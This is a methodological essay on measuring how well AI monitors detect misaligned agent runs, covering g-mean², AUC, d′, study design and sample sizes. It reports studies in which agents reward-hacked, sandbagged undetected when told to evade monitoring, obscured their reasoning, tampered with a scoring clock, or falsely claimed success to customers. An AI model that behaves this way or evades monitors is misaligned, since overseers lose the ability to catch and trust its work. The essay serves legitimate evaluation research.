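Guan and colleagues used GPT-5 Thinking as the monitor for most of their tests. They found the reasoning of most frontier models fairly but not perfectly monitorable. A monitor given only the reasoning did much better than one given only the actions and final answers, and a monitor given everything generally did best. Longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. In two large reinforcement-learning runs, monitorability rose early and then mostly held steady, with a noticeable dip in the middle of one. A small model reasoning at length can match the abilities of a larger one reasoning briefly and be easier to monitor, but this takes more compute.

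The evaluations also showed a sharp drop in monitorability when the researchers rewarded a model for obscuring its reasoning. Most of the drop came from shorter reasoning, but some of the later reasoning consisted of a single filler word such as "Weasel".

### What g-mean² leaves open

g-mean² has no comparable protection against a moved threshold. If the operator of the untrained invented monitor loosens its threshold so that false alarms go from 1% to 10%, 25% and 50%, g-mean² goes from 0.21 to 0.54, 0.60 and then back down to 0.47. It peaks at 0.61, where the threshold sits at the midpoint between the two curves. Training that makes a reluctant monitor readier to flag will therefore raise g-mean², up to that point, even if the monitor learns nothing.

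The score a monitor gets by guessing also depends on the share of runs it flags. Guan and colleagues give a random monitor's score as 0.25, which is correct only if it flags half of all runs. A monitor that flags 10% of runs at random scores 0.09.

A high g-mean² guarantees some discrimination. If the curves are equally wide, a score of 0.60 requires a d′ of at least 1.51. But a score of 0.54 could come from a d′ of 1.25 with the threshold at the midpoint, or from the invented monitor's d′ of 1.53 with a stricter threshold. A monitor with 64% hits and no false alarms gets the same score as one with 80% hits and 20% false alarms, as yongzx points out, though the difference would matter a lot to someone choosing which to deploy.

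The OpenAI researchers accept this limitation because their monitors often pass nearly every honest run. When the correct-pass rate is close to 1, g-mean² is almost equal to the hit rate, which they consider most important for safety as long as false alarms are not too common. They left setting the monitors to a common false-alarm rate for future work. They expect fewer false alarms on ordinary traffic than on their tests, and report anecdotally that false alarms have not been a big bottleneck for similar monitors on OpenAI's internal coding traffic.

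This seems reasonable for some of their evaluations and weak for others. Only the outcome-property evaluations test directly for misbehavior, and their low scores came mostly from false alarms, not misses. The exception was a set of tasks with missing information or broken tools, where agents pretended to have succeeded. Some of the false alarms elsewhere were arguably correct, because the monitors often flagged agents that had attempted sabotage and failed. These cases were labeled negative, so the researchers filtered some of them out.

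In the process evaluations, the researchers have no certain negatives, because an agent that gets the wrong answer may still have taken a known route and made an arithmetic mistake. They therefore set the correct-pass rate to 1, which makes the reported g-mean² equal to the hit rate. A monitor that claimed to see a known route in every run would get a perfect score, and the researchers rely on a separate set of handcrafted negatives to rule this out.

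In intervention evaluations, a monitor can get the maximum score for hits without catching every run the hint influenced. Suppose an agent picks answer D 25% of the time without the hint and 85% of the time with it. The hint must account for at least 60 of those 85 percentage points, or 71% of the hinted runs where the agent chose D. Since nobody can tell which runs these are, the monitor reaches the maximum once it flags 71% of the hinted runs where the agent chose D, and learning to find more would not raise its score.

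Rare misbehavior can still distort g-mean² in these evaluations, because it makes the labels unreliable. In the original paper, sandbagging appeared to become harder to monitor late in one training run. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the same team traced this apparent drop in monitorability to noise. The agent had mostly stopped responding to the incentive to sandbag, and the evaluation was counting ordinary wrong answers as sandbagging that the monitor had missed. The team now uses some of the samples to decide whether the incentive had an effect and the rest to score the monitor. With this filter, too few valid cases remained late in training to report a score.

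OpenAI said in the same post that it would report monitorability evaluations in future system cards. Outside work also uses the metric. For example, *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) adopts g-mean² as its main measure. The newest results are less encouraging than those of 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A fall in g-mean² could by itself mean more misses or more false alarms. But OpenAI also found that Astra is less likely to put incriminating information in its reasoning, and that it can sandbag undetected when told to evade monitoring. Both findings suggest that the monitor has weaker evidence, which changing the threshold would not fix.

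### METR's labeled runs

METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had been using AI monitors to look for cheating in its own tests, but had no known answers to check them against. In October 2025 it released MALT, a collection of 10,919 runs by 21 models on 403 tasks, mostly in software and research.

To find misaligned runs, METR searched existing runs for anomalous scores and for words such as "cheating" and "exploit", then had people review the results. This produced 103 natural examples of reward hacking but no severe natural examples of sandbagging. METR therefore instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to do things such as sabotage tasks, imitate a weaker model and refuse under a pretext, which added 1,505 runs. The model often mentioned these instructions in its reasoning, so METR had another model edit those mentions out.

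Contractors and METR staff reviewed 2,690 runs by hand, of which 1,014 were benign. The other 8,229 runs are presumed benign, with an estimated 6% of them mislabeled. METR tested monitors only on the reviewed runs. Each monitor read a run in chunks and scored it from 0 to 10, and the best results were:

| Behavior | AUC | Hit rate at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 0.96 | 87% |
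| Sandbagging | 0.91 | 78% |

METR summarizes the hit rates as 80% to 90%. It chose 5% because its staff have time to check roughly that share of runs during an evaluation. Neither measure depends on the threshold a monitor starts with, so the table is better evidence of discrimination than g-mean² or F1 would be.

The two columns also show that an AUC determines little about the hit rate at any particular threshold. If the scores for misaligned and benign runs formed equally wide bell curves, an AUC of 0.91 would imply a hit rate of only 60% at 5% false alarms, but METR's best sandbagging monitor caught 78%. This comparison assumes that the AUC and the 78% describe the same monitor. The scores for misaligned runs may be more spread out, with many blatant runs and some that look entirely innocent. The monitors also gave few scores between 0 and 10, and METR lists this poor calibration among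 the monitors' failures.

In METR's evaluation, hiding the agent's reasoning from the monitor made little difference to detecting reward hacking but clearly hurt detection of sandbagging. METR suggests that reward hacking shows up in the code an agent writes, while some sandbagging may appear only in its reasoning. The reward-hacking result is tentative because METR had few reward-hacking runs with visible reasoning.

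METR is cautious about all these numbers. The prompted examples are often obvious, and a model that chose to sandbag might hide it better. Some sandbagging may be impossible to detect in a single run, because it could look exactly like a weaker model doing its best. With about 100 reward-hacking runs, sampling error alone gives the 87% hit rate a range of roughly 79% to 92%. Monitors also missed some flagrant cases. One agent slowed the scoring clock by a factor of a thousand, and the monitor o4-mini gave the run a suspicion score of 0. METR concludes that a strong result on MALT is neither necessary nor sufficient for detecting real risks.

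METR's results also call for caution because all the prompted sandbagging in its table of runs came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while 988 of the 1,014 reviewed benign runs came from Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. A monitor could separate the two groups partly by the style of the model. METR found that telling the monitor which model it was watching made no difference, which is somewhat reassuring but doesn't rule this out.

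### Later tests with similar monitors

METR again used a fixed false-alarm rate in *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), where agents try to complete a hidden side task while working on a main task. It set the threshold for each monitor-agent pair so that the monitor flagged 5% of innocent runs. When monitors could also see GPT-5's reasoning, their average catch rate rose from 52% to 80%.

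A looser threshold can't explain the rise in the catch rate, because the false alarm rate stays at 5%. On the equal-width model, d′ rises from about 1.7 to 2.5, but these values are rough because the catch rates are averages over several monitors.

*RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct update to MALT. It combined eleven public datasets and tested six language models as monitors on 5,021 examples from six of those datasets. The best model, Qwen 3.5 Flash, had an AUC of 0.962 overall. On MALT and TRACE, the two datasets of long runs with tool use, the five models tested on both had AUCs between 0.79 and 0.90. These AUCs can't be compared with METR's figures because *RH-Detect* used a different selection of MALT runs, counting prompted sabotage as reward hacking and leaving out very long runs.

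With a common cut-off that flags any run scoring at least 50 out of 100, GPT-5 Nano flagged 35% of clean runs and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite flagged 2%. Part of this gap comes from where each model's scores tend to fall. GPT-5 Nano also discriminated less well, with an AUC of 0.817 compared with Gemini's 0.960, but the false-alarm rates alone could not establish this difference in discrimination.

The same cut-off can make a monitor flag a larger share of runs on some datasets than on others. GPT-5 Nano's accuracy was 0.83 on MALT and TRACE and 0.74 on the other datasets, whereas the stronger models were less accurate on MALT and TRACE. Calculating from the published differences gives GPT-5 Nano a hit rate 15 points lower on MALT and TRACE and a false-alarm rate about 35 points lower. Its AUC was also higher there, 0.87 against 0.81, so the gain in accuracy reflects both better discrimination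 and a higher effective threshold.

### What an AUC can hide

An AUC gives equal weight to every false-alarm rate from 0% to 100%, but nobody would run a monitor that flags half of all honest work. For the invented monitor, 95% of the area under the curve lies at false-alarm rates above 10%. *DACTYL* (2025), a study of tools that detect AI-written text, also argues that the high false-alarm region inflates the score. It recommends the partial AUC, or a stricter version that also sets a minimum hit rate.

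Two monitors with the same AUC can perform very differently at the false-positive rates that matter. Both monitors below have an AUC of 0.86. The first is the invented monitor before training, and the second has a misaligned curve twice as wide as its honest curve.

| False-alarm rate | Hit rate, equal widths | Hit rate, misaligned curve twice as wide |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 21% | 52% |
| 5% | 46% | 65% |
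| 10% | 60% | 72% |
| 25% | 81% | 81% |
| 50% | 94% | 89% |

The two monitors' ROC curves cross at a false-alarm rate of about 26%. A team that can check only 1% of honest runs would catch more than twice as many misaligned runs with the second monitor. When the curves cross, neither monitor is better at every threshold, so the question of whether training "improved discrimination" may have no single answer. Training may have improved it at strict thresholds and worsened it at loose ones.

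ROC curves seem to cross in practice. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) covers probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations. In one experiment, tuning a probe for partial AUC, the area under the curve up to a 10% false-alarm rate, lowered its full AUC from 0.934 to 0.918. But at a threshold meant to keep false alarms below 10%, its hit rate rose from 78% to 81% and its false-alarm rate fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. The new curve must be higher in that region and, because its total area shrank, lower somewhere else. A researcher who chose between the probes by full AUC would therefore have picked the worse one for this use.

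That result is suggestive at best, since the experiment was exploratory and the researchers had already looked at the test results. The hit rate of a version tuned for 5% false alarms fell from 72% to 57%. Partial AUC measures the right part of the curve but relies on fewer honest runs, and in a test with 100 honest runs, a 1% false-alarm rate means one flagged run.

An AUC may also reflect differences between tasks rather than between honest and misaligned work. If most cheating happens on hard problems, a monitor could get a good pooled AUC by giving every hard problem a high score. *hacktrace* (2026) guards against this by averaging separate AUCs for each programming problem, so the monitor has to tell cheating from honest attempts at the same problem. In *Lightweight Restraints for Powerful Agents* (2026), for example, GPT-6 Luna's AUC for reward hacking was 0.89 over all runs but 0.76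 on one problem.

A detector with a good AUC can still raise mostly false alarms. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes a detector with an AUC of 0.88. When its threshold was set to catch about 80% of attacks and attacks made up 2% of runs, it raised 12 false alerts for every true one. It wrongly flagged 12% of ordinary benign runs but 39% of benign runs chosen to be difficult. A threshold chosen to give a certain false-alarm rate on a test's benign runs may therefore give a different rate on real traffic, and how to set the rate there is a separate problem.

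### If a paper reports only one number

It is often possible to recover the hit rate and false-alarm rate from other numbers in the paper, and then compute d′ and c. What to look for depends on the measure:

- **Hit rate:** Look for the false-alarm rate on the same test. According to *GPT-5.5 The System Card*, a commentary on OpenAI's safety document for that model, a classifier flagged 20 of 21 serious incidents, which is not evidence of skill on its own.
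- **Accuracy:** Look for the base rate, and compare the result with a monitor that never flags. If the paper also gives the hit rate, F = 1 − (accuracy − πH)/(1 − π).
- **Precision or F1:** Look for the base rate and the hit rate. With precision P, F = πH(1 − P)/[P(1 − π)]. Don't compare these measures across tests with different base rates.
- **Balanced accuracy or g-mean²:** Look for the hit rate. F is 1 + H − 2 × balanced accuracy, or 1 − g-mean²/H. Check that the study measured false alarms at all.
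- **AUC:** Check that it comes from scores, not yes/no verdicts, and whether it compares runs across different tasks. Then look for the hit rate at a false-alarm rate the developer could afford.
- **Partial AUC or hit rate at a fixed false-alarm rate:** Check the number of honest runs and how closely they resemble the work the monitor will see. Before-and-after figures should use the same limit.

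## Designing a before-and-after comparison

Suppose a developer tests human reviewers on a set of runs, trains them for an hour and tests them again on a second set, and their d′ goes up. The training may not be the reason, because the reviewers also got practice from the first test, and the second set of runs may have been easier.

A better study randomly assigns reviewers to two groups. One gets the training, and the other gets equally long training unrelated to spotting misbehavior. Everyone rates one set of runs beforehand and a different, matched set afterwards, and half of each group takes the two sets in the opposite order. The researchers keep the rating scale the same throughout, along with what they tell reviewers about how common misaligned runs are and how serious each kind of mistake is.

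### What each part of the design rules out

The control group shows how much reviewers would have changed without the training. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, reanalyzed studies of games that teach players to recognize false news. In one study the players' AUC rose from 0.86 to 0.89, but the control group's rose from 0.84 to 0.86. Much of the players' gain may therefore have come from something other than the game.

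Control groups in this research often played Tetris, and those participants could probably guess that they were not expected to improve. A sham course that looks useful is a stricter control. *A Tutorial for Deception Detection Analysis* (Zloteanu and Vuorre, 2024) analyzes artificial data modeled on a real experiment in which judges received training in reading emotions, bogus training or no training. Both types of training appeared to improve discrimination over no training, each with a probability of about 99%. A researcher who had compared only the emotion training with no training would have attributed the improvement to the emotional cues.

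Using different runs in the two tests stops reviewers from recognizing runs they have already seen, but the two sets may not be equally hard. In an experiment by Roozenbeek and colleagues that Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalyzed, people who had not yet played the game had an average AUC of 0.75 on one set of news items and 0.83 on the other. If everyone had taken the harder set first, average AUC would have risen by 0.08 even if nobody had learned anything. When half of each group takes the sets in the opposite order, the difference in difficulty cancels out.

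The first test might also alert reviewers to what to look for and make the training more effective than it would be alone. To check, researchers can add a group that gets the training and takes only the second test. Roozenbeek and colleagues did this and found no significant difference.

Both tests should contain the same number of runs. In *The sampling distribution of d'*, Miller (1996) simulated 5,000 experiments comparing 20 people who each judged 20 signal and 20 noise trials with 20 people who each judged 80 of each type. Everyone had the same true d′ of 2.56, but the group with the shorter test had a significantly higher d′ in 8.8% of the experiments, compared with the 2.5% expected by chance.

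People adjust their criterion to the base rate they are told. Levi and colleagues ran a memory experiment in which half of the words in every test were old. They asked participants to aim for 30% "old" answers in one test and 70% in the other, implying that these were roughly the true rates. Participants answered "old" 41% and 60% of the time. Training can also imply a base rate by accident. If nine out of ten training examples show an agent cheating, reviewers may conclude that most agents cheat. Telling both groups the true base rate before each test reduces this risk. It also helps to tell them the payoffs, such as a bonus for each hit and a penalty for each false alarm.

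Graded ratings provide the several ROC points needed to estimate the widths of the two curves. Levi and colleagues used a six-point scale, with 1 to 3 labeled "new" and 4 to 6 labeled "old", so each answer gave both a yes/no verdict and a rating. They excluded 269 of their 1,485 participants for using too few of the ratings, so it is worth asking reviewers to use the whole scale.

An hour of training on how agents cheat makes it fairly obvious that the researchers hope to see more cheating flagged, and some reviewers will flag more for that reason. The control group gets no such hint, so even with these precautions, the analysis has to separate d′ from the criterion.

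### Testing an AI monitor

An AI monitor that starts each review afresh doesn't remember the first test, so it can judge the same runs before and after training. Both tests are then equally difficult, so there is no need to swap sets. This works only if the training never used those runs.

Everything else about the monitor's setup should stay the same, including the scale on which it reports suspicion. Temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, is easy to overlook. Cacioli tested three small language models on factual questions at temperatures from 0.1 to 2.0, expecting temperature to move only the criterion. The criterion moved, but AUC also rose by 0.07 to 0.15, even though the models answered fewer questions correctly. The higher temperature had spread out the confidence scores without adding any knowledge. A developer who changed the temperature while training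 a monitor could mistake a similar effect for learning.

A monitor may score the same run differently each time, so researchers should take several samples per run, using the same number before and after training. The numbers should match because averaging samples improves discrimination even without training. If random sampling caused half of the variance in the invented monitor's scores, averaging five samples per run would raise its d′ from 1.53 to 1.98. The number of distinct runs still matters most to the size of the test, and taking ten samples from each of 100 runs doesn't increase it.

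A control is useful here too. For a reworded prompt, the control could be an equally long addition about something irrelevant. For a fine-tuned monitor, it could be a copy of the model fine-tuned for just as long on unrelated examples. Fine-tuning results also depend on things that vary by chance, such as the order of the examples, and repeating the training a few times shows how much the results vary.

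### The analysis as one regression

A probit regression estimates d′, the criterion and the effect of training on both in a single step. It predicts the z-value of the probability that the monitor flags a run:

z(probability of a flag) = b₀ + b₁·run + b₂·training + b₃·run·training

Here "run" is +½ for a misaligned run and −½ for an honest one, and "training" is 0 before training and 1 after.

Before training, the last two terms are zero, so the equation gives z(H) = b₀ + ½b₁ for misaligned runs and z(F) = b₀ − ½b₁ for honest ones. Their difference, b₁, is d′, and their average, b₀, is −c. After training, the difference becomes b₁ + b₃ and the average becomes b₀ + b₂. So b₃, called the interaction, is the change in d′, and b₂ is minus the change in the criterion.

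For the two versions of the invented monitor's training, the coefficients are:

| Coefficient | Meaning | Rates go to 80% and 25% | Rates go to 80% and 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| b₀ | −c before training | −0.51 | −0.51 |
| b₁ | d′ before training | 1.53 | 1.53 |
| b₂ | minus the change in c | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| b₃ | change in d′ | −0.02 | 0.59 |

Many programs would code honest runs as 0 and misaligned runs as 1 instead of using ±½. b₂ would then be the change in z(F), which is 0.61 in the third column and exactly zero in the fourth. Both codings are legitimate, but only the ±½ coding gives the criterion as the earlier sections define it.

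The regression can include a control group if "training" equals 1 only for judgments that the trained group made after its training. It then also needs terms for the group and the time of the test, and the interaction of each with the type of run. With these terms, b₃ is the change in the trained group's d′ minus the change in the control group's.

The same approach works for ratings. An ordinal probit model estimates a separate cut-off between each pair of neighboring ratings (R-bloggers, *Ordinal Regression as a Model for Signal Detection*, 2022). Interactions with the type of run still measure discrimination, and main effects still measure bias. For a training study, the model should also let the misaligned curve have its own width and let that width change after training. The cut-offs should be able to move separately, because training may make reviewers more willing to use the extreme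 ratings.

### Why reviewers and runs need random effects

Reviewers differ in how suspicious they are and in how well they discriminate. Pooling their verdicts hides these differences and can make a change in thresholds look like better discrimination. The two reviewers from earlier each had a d′ of about 1.5 but very different thresholds, so their pooled d′ was only 1.26. If training taught both to set their thresholds at the midpoint between the curves, each would have about 78% hits and 22% false alarms. Their pooled d′ would rise by 0.27, to 1.53, although neither had learned to discriminate any better.

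Runs also differ in how suspicious they look. Lie-detection researchers have found that some people seem dishonest whether or not they are lying, and that a few liars are so transparent that they may account for most of judges' above-chance performance. Similarly, some honest runs probably look suspicious to almost everyone, and some cheating is blatant. If 50 reviewers judge the same 20 misaligned runs, and the training happens to describe a trick that appears in three of them, the hit rate could rise a lot. Treating the result as 1,000 independent judgments would greatly overstate its certainty, because a new set of runs might not contain the trick.

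Random effects deal with both problems. The regression estimates a separate threshold and discrimination for each reviewer, assuming that these vary between reviewers according to a normal distribution whose spread is estimated from the data. It also estimates how likely each run is to attract flags. In a training study, the model should also let the effect of training vary between reviewers and between runs. Because each reviewer's estimates also use data from the other reviewers, d′ stays finite without a correction even for a reviewer who flags every misaligned run.

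Treating verdicts as independent can greatly narrow the interval for d′. The example data that Zloteanu and Vuorre analyzed had 106 judges with 40 verdicts each, or 4,240 in all. If these verdicts were independent, the 95% interval would be about ±0.08. They estimated d′ at zero, with an interval from −0.35 to 0.38, using a model with random effects for judges and for the people in the videos. Murayama, Sakaki and colleagues found in simulations of memory research that such models controlled false positives better than the usual method of calculating one score per participant.

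Pooling can also distort the shape of the ROC curve. Pratte, Rouder and Morey (2010), in *Separating Mnemonic Process From Participant and Item Effects*, give an example in which half of the items are easy (d′ = 3) and half are hard (d′ = 1). The signal and noise distributions are equally wide for each item, but in the averaged data the signal distribution looks 1.39 times as wide as the noise distribution because it combines two distributions with different peaks. A test that mixes blatant and subtle cheating would have the same effect. For a developer who wants to know how many runs a monitor will catch, that mixture is real and belongs in the estimate. But the mixture has to be the same in both tests, or the apparent widths may change even though the monitor hasn't.

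### How many runs the study needs

The standard error of d′ comes from an approximation by Gourevitch and Galanter:

SE² = H(1 − H) / [M·φ(z(H))²] + F(1 − F) / [N·φ(z(F))²]

M is the number of misaligned runs, N is the number of honest ones, and φ is the height of the standard bell curve at the point in brackets. Miller compared the resulting confidence intervals with exact calculations and found them quite accurate for d′ up to 2.5 with more than 50 to 100 trials of each kind.

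With 100 runs of each kind, the two terms for the invented monitor before training are 0.016 and 0.029, so SE² is 0.045. After the training that only moved its threshold, they are 0.020 and 0.019, so SE² is 0.039. If the two tests are independent, SE² for the change in d′ is the sum, 0.084. The standard error is the square root, 0.29, and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side, or ±0.57.

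The measured change of −0.02 is therefore compatible with anything from a fall of 0.59 to a rise of 0.55. The earlier conclusion that training had moved only the threshold assumed that the rates were exact. If the same rates came from a real test with 100 runs of each kind, this monitor could have improved almost as much as the one that did improve.

That monitor's d′ rose by 0.59, but the interval runs from −0.02 to 1.19, so the study would report no significant change in discrimination. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement that large, the study would need about 215 runs of each kind in each test. Detecting an improvement half that size would take about four times as many.

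The criterion can be measured more precisely than d′. It is half the sum of the two z-values, while d′ is their difference, so its standard error is half as large. The invented monitor's criterion moved by −0.60 with an interval of ±0.28, which is clearly significant. A study may therefore report that training significantly shifted the criterion but did not significantly change d′ only because it measured the criterion more precisely.

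The interval for d′ narrows slowly as the tests get larger:

| Runs of each kind in each test | 95% interval for the change in d′ |
|---|---|
| 100 | ±0.57 |
| 200 | ±0.40 |
| 400 | ±0.28 |
| 800 | ±0.20 |
| 3,200 | ±0.10 |

A control group adds its own uncertainty. If a control monitor stays at 60% and 10% on 100 runs of each kind, the interval for the difference between the trained and control monitors' changes is ±0.82. When the monitors are people, researchers can narrow the interval by recruiting more of them. Forty reviewers in each group, each judging 20 runs of each kind per test, would narrow it to about ±0.29, before allowing for differences between reviewers and between runs.

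Testing an AI monitor on the same runs before and after training narrows the interval for the change in d′, because the monitor will often misjudge the same runs both times. If the two d′ estimates have a correlation of 0.5, the interval with 100 runs of each kind shrinks from ±0.57 to ±0.40. The simplest way to get the correct interval is to resample the test runs many times, keeping each run's before and after scores together, and measure how much the change in d′ varies.

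### Showing that discrimination did not change

A nonsignificant result doesn't show that there is no effect. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles in one psychology journal, and in almost all of them the authors had based that conclusion on a nonsignificant result. A study can show that any change in d′ from training is too small to matter, though not that the change is exactly zero.

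Before seeing the data, researchers choose the smallest change in d′ they would care about. They can do this by converting changes in d′ into changes in the hit rate. At a 10% false-alarm rate, the invented monitor catches 60% of misaligned runs before training. Raising its d′ by 0.1 would bring that to 64%, and raising it by 0.2 would bring it to 67%. A developer who wouldn't pay for training that caught seven more of every hundred misaligned runs could set the limits at ±0.2. Zloteanu and Vuorre used ±0.1 in their example but called the choice arbitrary, and their data were too uncertain to establish whether any effect was inside or outside that range.

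The equivalence test then consists of two one-sided tests, one for whether the data rule out a change as low as −0.2 and the other for whether they rule out a change as high as +0.2. Both pass at the 5% level if and only if the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between those limits. For the invented monitor, that interval runs from −0.50 to 0.46, so the test fails by a wide margin. The change is neither significantly different from zero nor demonstrably small, a result Lakens calls undetermined.

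His sample-size formula, adapted to d′, gives about 1,800 runs of each kind in each test for an 80% chance of showing that d′ changed by less than 0.2 in either direction, if the true change is zero. A developer who only wants to rule out a worthwhile improvement can test only the upper limit, which takes about 1,300. Isager and Fitzgerald recommend a three-sided version that tests whether the effect lies below, within or above the limits, without raising error rates or reducing statistical power.

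A large enough study can also find a change that is statistically significant but too small to matter, such as a rise of 0.08 in d′ with 10,000 runs of each kind.

### Reading the result

The possible outcomes below are for a monitor that starts at 60% hits and 10% false alarms. "Unchanged" means the interval lies inside the limits chosen in advance. Changes are measured against the control group.

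| d′ | c | Example after training | What it implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Unchanged | 71% hits, 6% false alarms | The monitor discriminates better and makes fewer mistakes of both kinds. |
| Unchanged | Moved | 80% hits, 25% false alarms | Only the flagging rate changed. The developer could have moved the threshold without training. |
| Up | Moved | 80% hits, 10% false alarms | The monitor discriminates better. The new threshold may or may not suit the developer. |
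| Unchanged | Unchanged | 60% hits, 10% false alarms | The training had no effect worth having. |
| Undetermined | Any | 80% hits, 25% false alarms on 100 runs of each kind | The study was too small to tell. |

If the curves may have different widths, d_a should take the place of d′.

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham point out that c, the measure of bias, changes when people move their threshold, but also when everything they look at shifts along the scale of evidence. After an hour of reading about cheating agents, a reviewer may find every run more suspicious, including the honest ones, and flag more runs without having decided to be stricter. The verdicts and the conclusion about discrimination are the same in both cases, but reminding this reviewer to be careful about false alarms might not undo the change.

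### A group told only to flag more

The most direct way to test whether training did more than loosen reviewers' threshold is to compare trained reviewers with untrained ones who are told to flag more runs. This third group takes both tests but gets the instruction instead of training. If it has the same hit rate as the trained group at the same false-alarm rate, training improved discrimination no more than the instruction did.

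The comparison doesn't require assuming that scores follow bell curves. Suppose the trained group reaches 80% hits and 25% false alarms, and the instructed group flags more until it also has 25% false alarms. If the bell curves for honest and misaligned runs are equally wide, the instructed group will have about 81% hits. If the misaligned curve is one and a half times as wide as the honest one, the instructed group will have only 74%, and the trained group's 80% would be a real improvement. Measuring the instructed group's hit rate shows which is the case. The samples must be large, because with 100 misaligned runs per group, the 95% interval for a difference of six percentage points is about ±12 points.

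The experiment by Levi and colleagues shows how to give such an instruction. They revealed the target rate only after participants had studied the words, so that it couldn't affect learning, and told them nine times during each test how often they had recently answered "old". The ROC curves from the two tests overlapped, as they should if only the threshold changed. The researchers then divided the 960 usable participants into many smaller experiments, and the results matched their simulations. Comparing d_a produced a false difference about 5% of the time, and comparing d′ did so more often.

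People move only part of the way to such a target, so it makes sense to give different reviewers different targets. Their results then trace out part of the untrained group's ROC curve, and the researchers can check whether the trained group lies above it.

If an AI monitor gives scores, researchers can make the comparison without instructing it, by lowering the threshold on its scores from before training until the false-alarm rate matches the trained monitor's. An instruction might even reduce discrimination. When Cacioli prompted language models to be cautious, the criterion hardly moved, but d_a, a measure of discrimination, fell by between 0.11 and 0.25. A current monitor may well respond differently, but moving the threshold on existing scores doesn't depend on how it responds to instructions.

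### Picking the misaligned run from a pair

In a two-alternative test, the reviewer sees one misaligned run and one honest run and has to say which is misaligned. General suspicion doesn't help, because a reviewer who finds everything suspicious still has to choose the more suspicious of the two. Wanting to please the researchers by flagging more runs doesn't help either, because every reviewer flags exactly one run per pair.

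The share of correct choices equals the AUC, so the training that improved the invented monitor's discrimination would raise that share from 86% to 93%. Detecting the rise with 80% probability takes about 270 pairs in each test, somewhat more than the 215 runs of each kind needed with yes/no verdicts. But the share of correct choices doesn't depend on the threshold.

Reviewers may favor the run on the left or the one they read first, so the misaligned run should appear equally often in each position. Even then, training that only reduced a preference for the left would raise the share of correct answers without improving discrimination. To remove this effect, the analysis should count "left" as a flag, so that H is the share of "left" answers when the misaligned run is on the left and F is the share when it is on the right. Then d′ is [z(H) − z(F)]/√2.

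The pairs also need to be hard enough. Cacioli gave three language models a similar test with four options, and two of them got 97.5% and 94.5% right, which left too little room to measure differences between strong performers. He recommends aiming for 70% to 85% correct, because d′ estimates are most precise in that range. Both runs in a pair should come from the same task. Otherwise, reviewers might do well just by knowing which tasks agents tend to cheat on.

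A reviewer who sees two runs side by side may notice that only one agent edited a test file, a clue that would be easy to miss in a single run. Monitors in use rarely have an honest run of the same task for comparison, so before relying on a gain measured on pairs, a developer should check that it also appears in the ratings of single runs.

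## Choosing the test runs and their labels

A careful before-and-after comparison can still give the wrong answer if the test contains the wrong runs or labels. A control group does little to prevent this, because if training teaches a monitor to exploit a quirk of the test material, only the trained group learns it. The trained group's advantage over the control group then looks like better discrimination.

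### Honest failures

A test with only misaligned runs can't measure a monitor's false-alarm rate. If the invented monitor's hit rate rises from 60% to 80% on such a test, its d′ after training could be 2.12, 1.52 or 0.84, depending on whether it would flag 10%, 25% or 50% of honest runs. Papers that use such tests usually report only a "detection rate" or recall.

A test in which every honest run succeeds has a flaw that is harder to notice. An agent that cheats has usually not done the task, so a monitor can do well on such a test just by detecting failure. Suppose the invented monitor learns only to detect failure. After training, it flags 80% of failed runs, whether or not the agent cheated, and 10% of successful ones.

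| Honest runs in the test | Before training | After training | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 successes | 60% hits, 10% false alarms | 80% hits, 10% false alarms | 1.53, then 2.12 |
| 50 successes, 50 failures | 60% hits, 10% false alarms | 80% hits, 45% false alarms | 1.53, then 0.97 |
| 100 failures | 60% hits, 10% false alarms | 80% hits, 80% false alarms | 1.53, then 0 |

The first row is identical to the result for the monitor that really improved. Only a separate false-alarm rate for honest failures distinguishes the two monitors. For example, a small monitor in *Hacking or Just Failing?* flagged 48% of honest failures and 35% of honest successes.

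The choice of comparison runs also affects how to interpret the results of *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026). Advani studied customer-service agents that claim success when the database shows otherwise, for example by telling a customer that a refund has gone through when none has. Five AI judges read the runs and answered whether the agent had completed the task, with a confidence rating. Advani tried several prompts, including one that gave the judges the full task specification. The best combination of judge and prompt, which used Claude Sonnet 4.5, had an AUC of only 0.64 for telling false successes from real ones, or a d′ of about 0.5.

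The text of the runs contained evidence that the judges missed. When each method could flag 10% of runs, a simple classifier that Advani trained on word frequencies caught 72% of the false successes, and the best judge caught 13%. The judges seem to have relied on confident language, since they rated runs with phrases such as "successfully" as more complete, regardless of what had happened.

Advani also compared false successes with failures that the agent admitted, and here the judges' AUCs were between 0.18 and 0.30, below chance. These low AUCs don't necessarily mean the judges performed badly, because neither kind of run completed its task and a perfect judge would label both "not completed". If that judge were slightly more confident in the label when the agent admitted failing, its AUC would be close to zero even though all its verdicts were correct. The same problem affects Advani's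 second benchmark, AppWorld, where every run in the judges' test had failed and the best judge scored 0.54.

The comparison with real successes is therefore the better evidence that these judges missed false claims. The judges were models from 2024 and 2025, and current ones may do better. They also had to decide whether the task was complete, not whether the agent lied, and an agent that wrongly believes its refund went through is not lying.

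### Failed attempts and unchecked runs

Agents sometimes try to cheat and fail, for instance by deleting one failing test when another still exposes the bug. Researchers can count such a run as misaligned, leave it out, or count it as honest because the agent gained nothing.

Suppose a test has 100 successful cheating attempts, 50 failed attempts and 100 honest runs, and training only teaches the monitor to recognize failed attempts. The monitor flags 10 failed attempts before training and 30 after. It flags 60 successful attempts and 10 honest runs both before and after.

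| Treatment of failed attempts | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as misaligned | 47%, then 60% | 10%, then 10% | 1.20, then 1.53 |
| Leave them out | 60%, then 60% | 10%, then 10% | 1.53, then 1.53 |
| Count them as honest | 60%, then 60% | 13%, then 27% | 1.36, then 0.88 |

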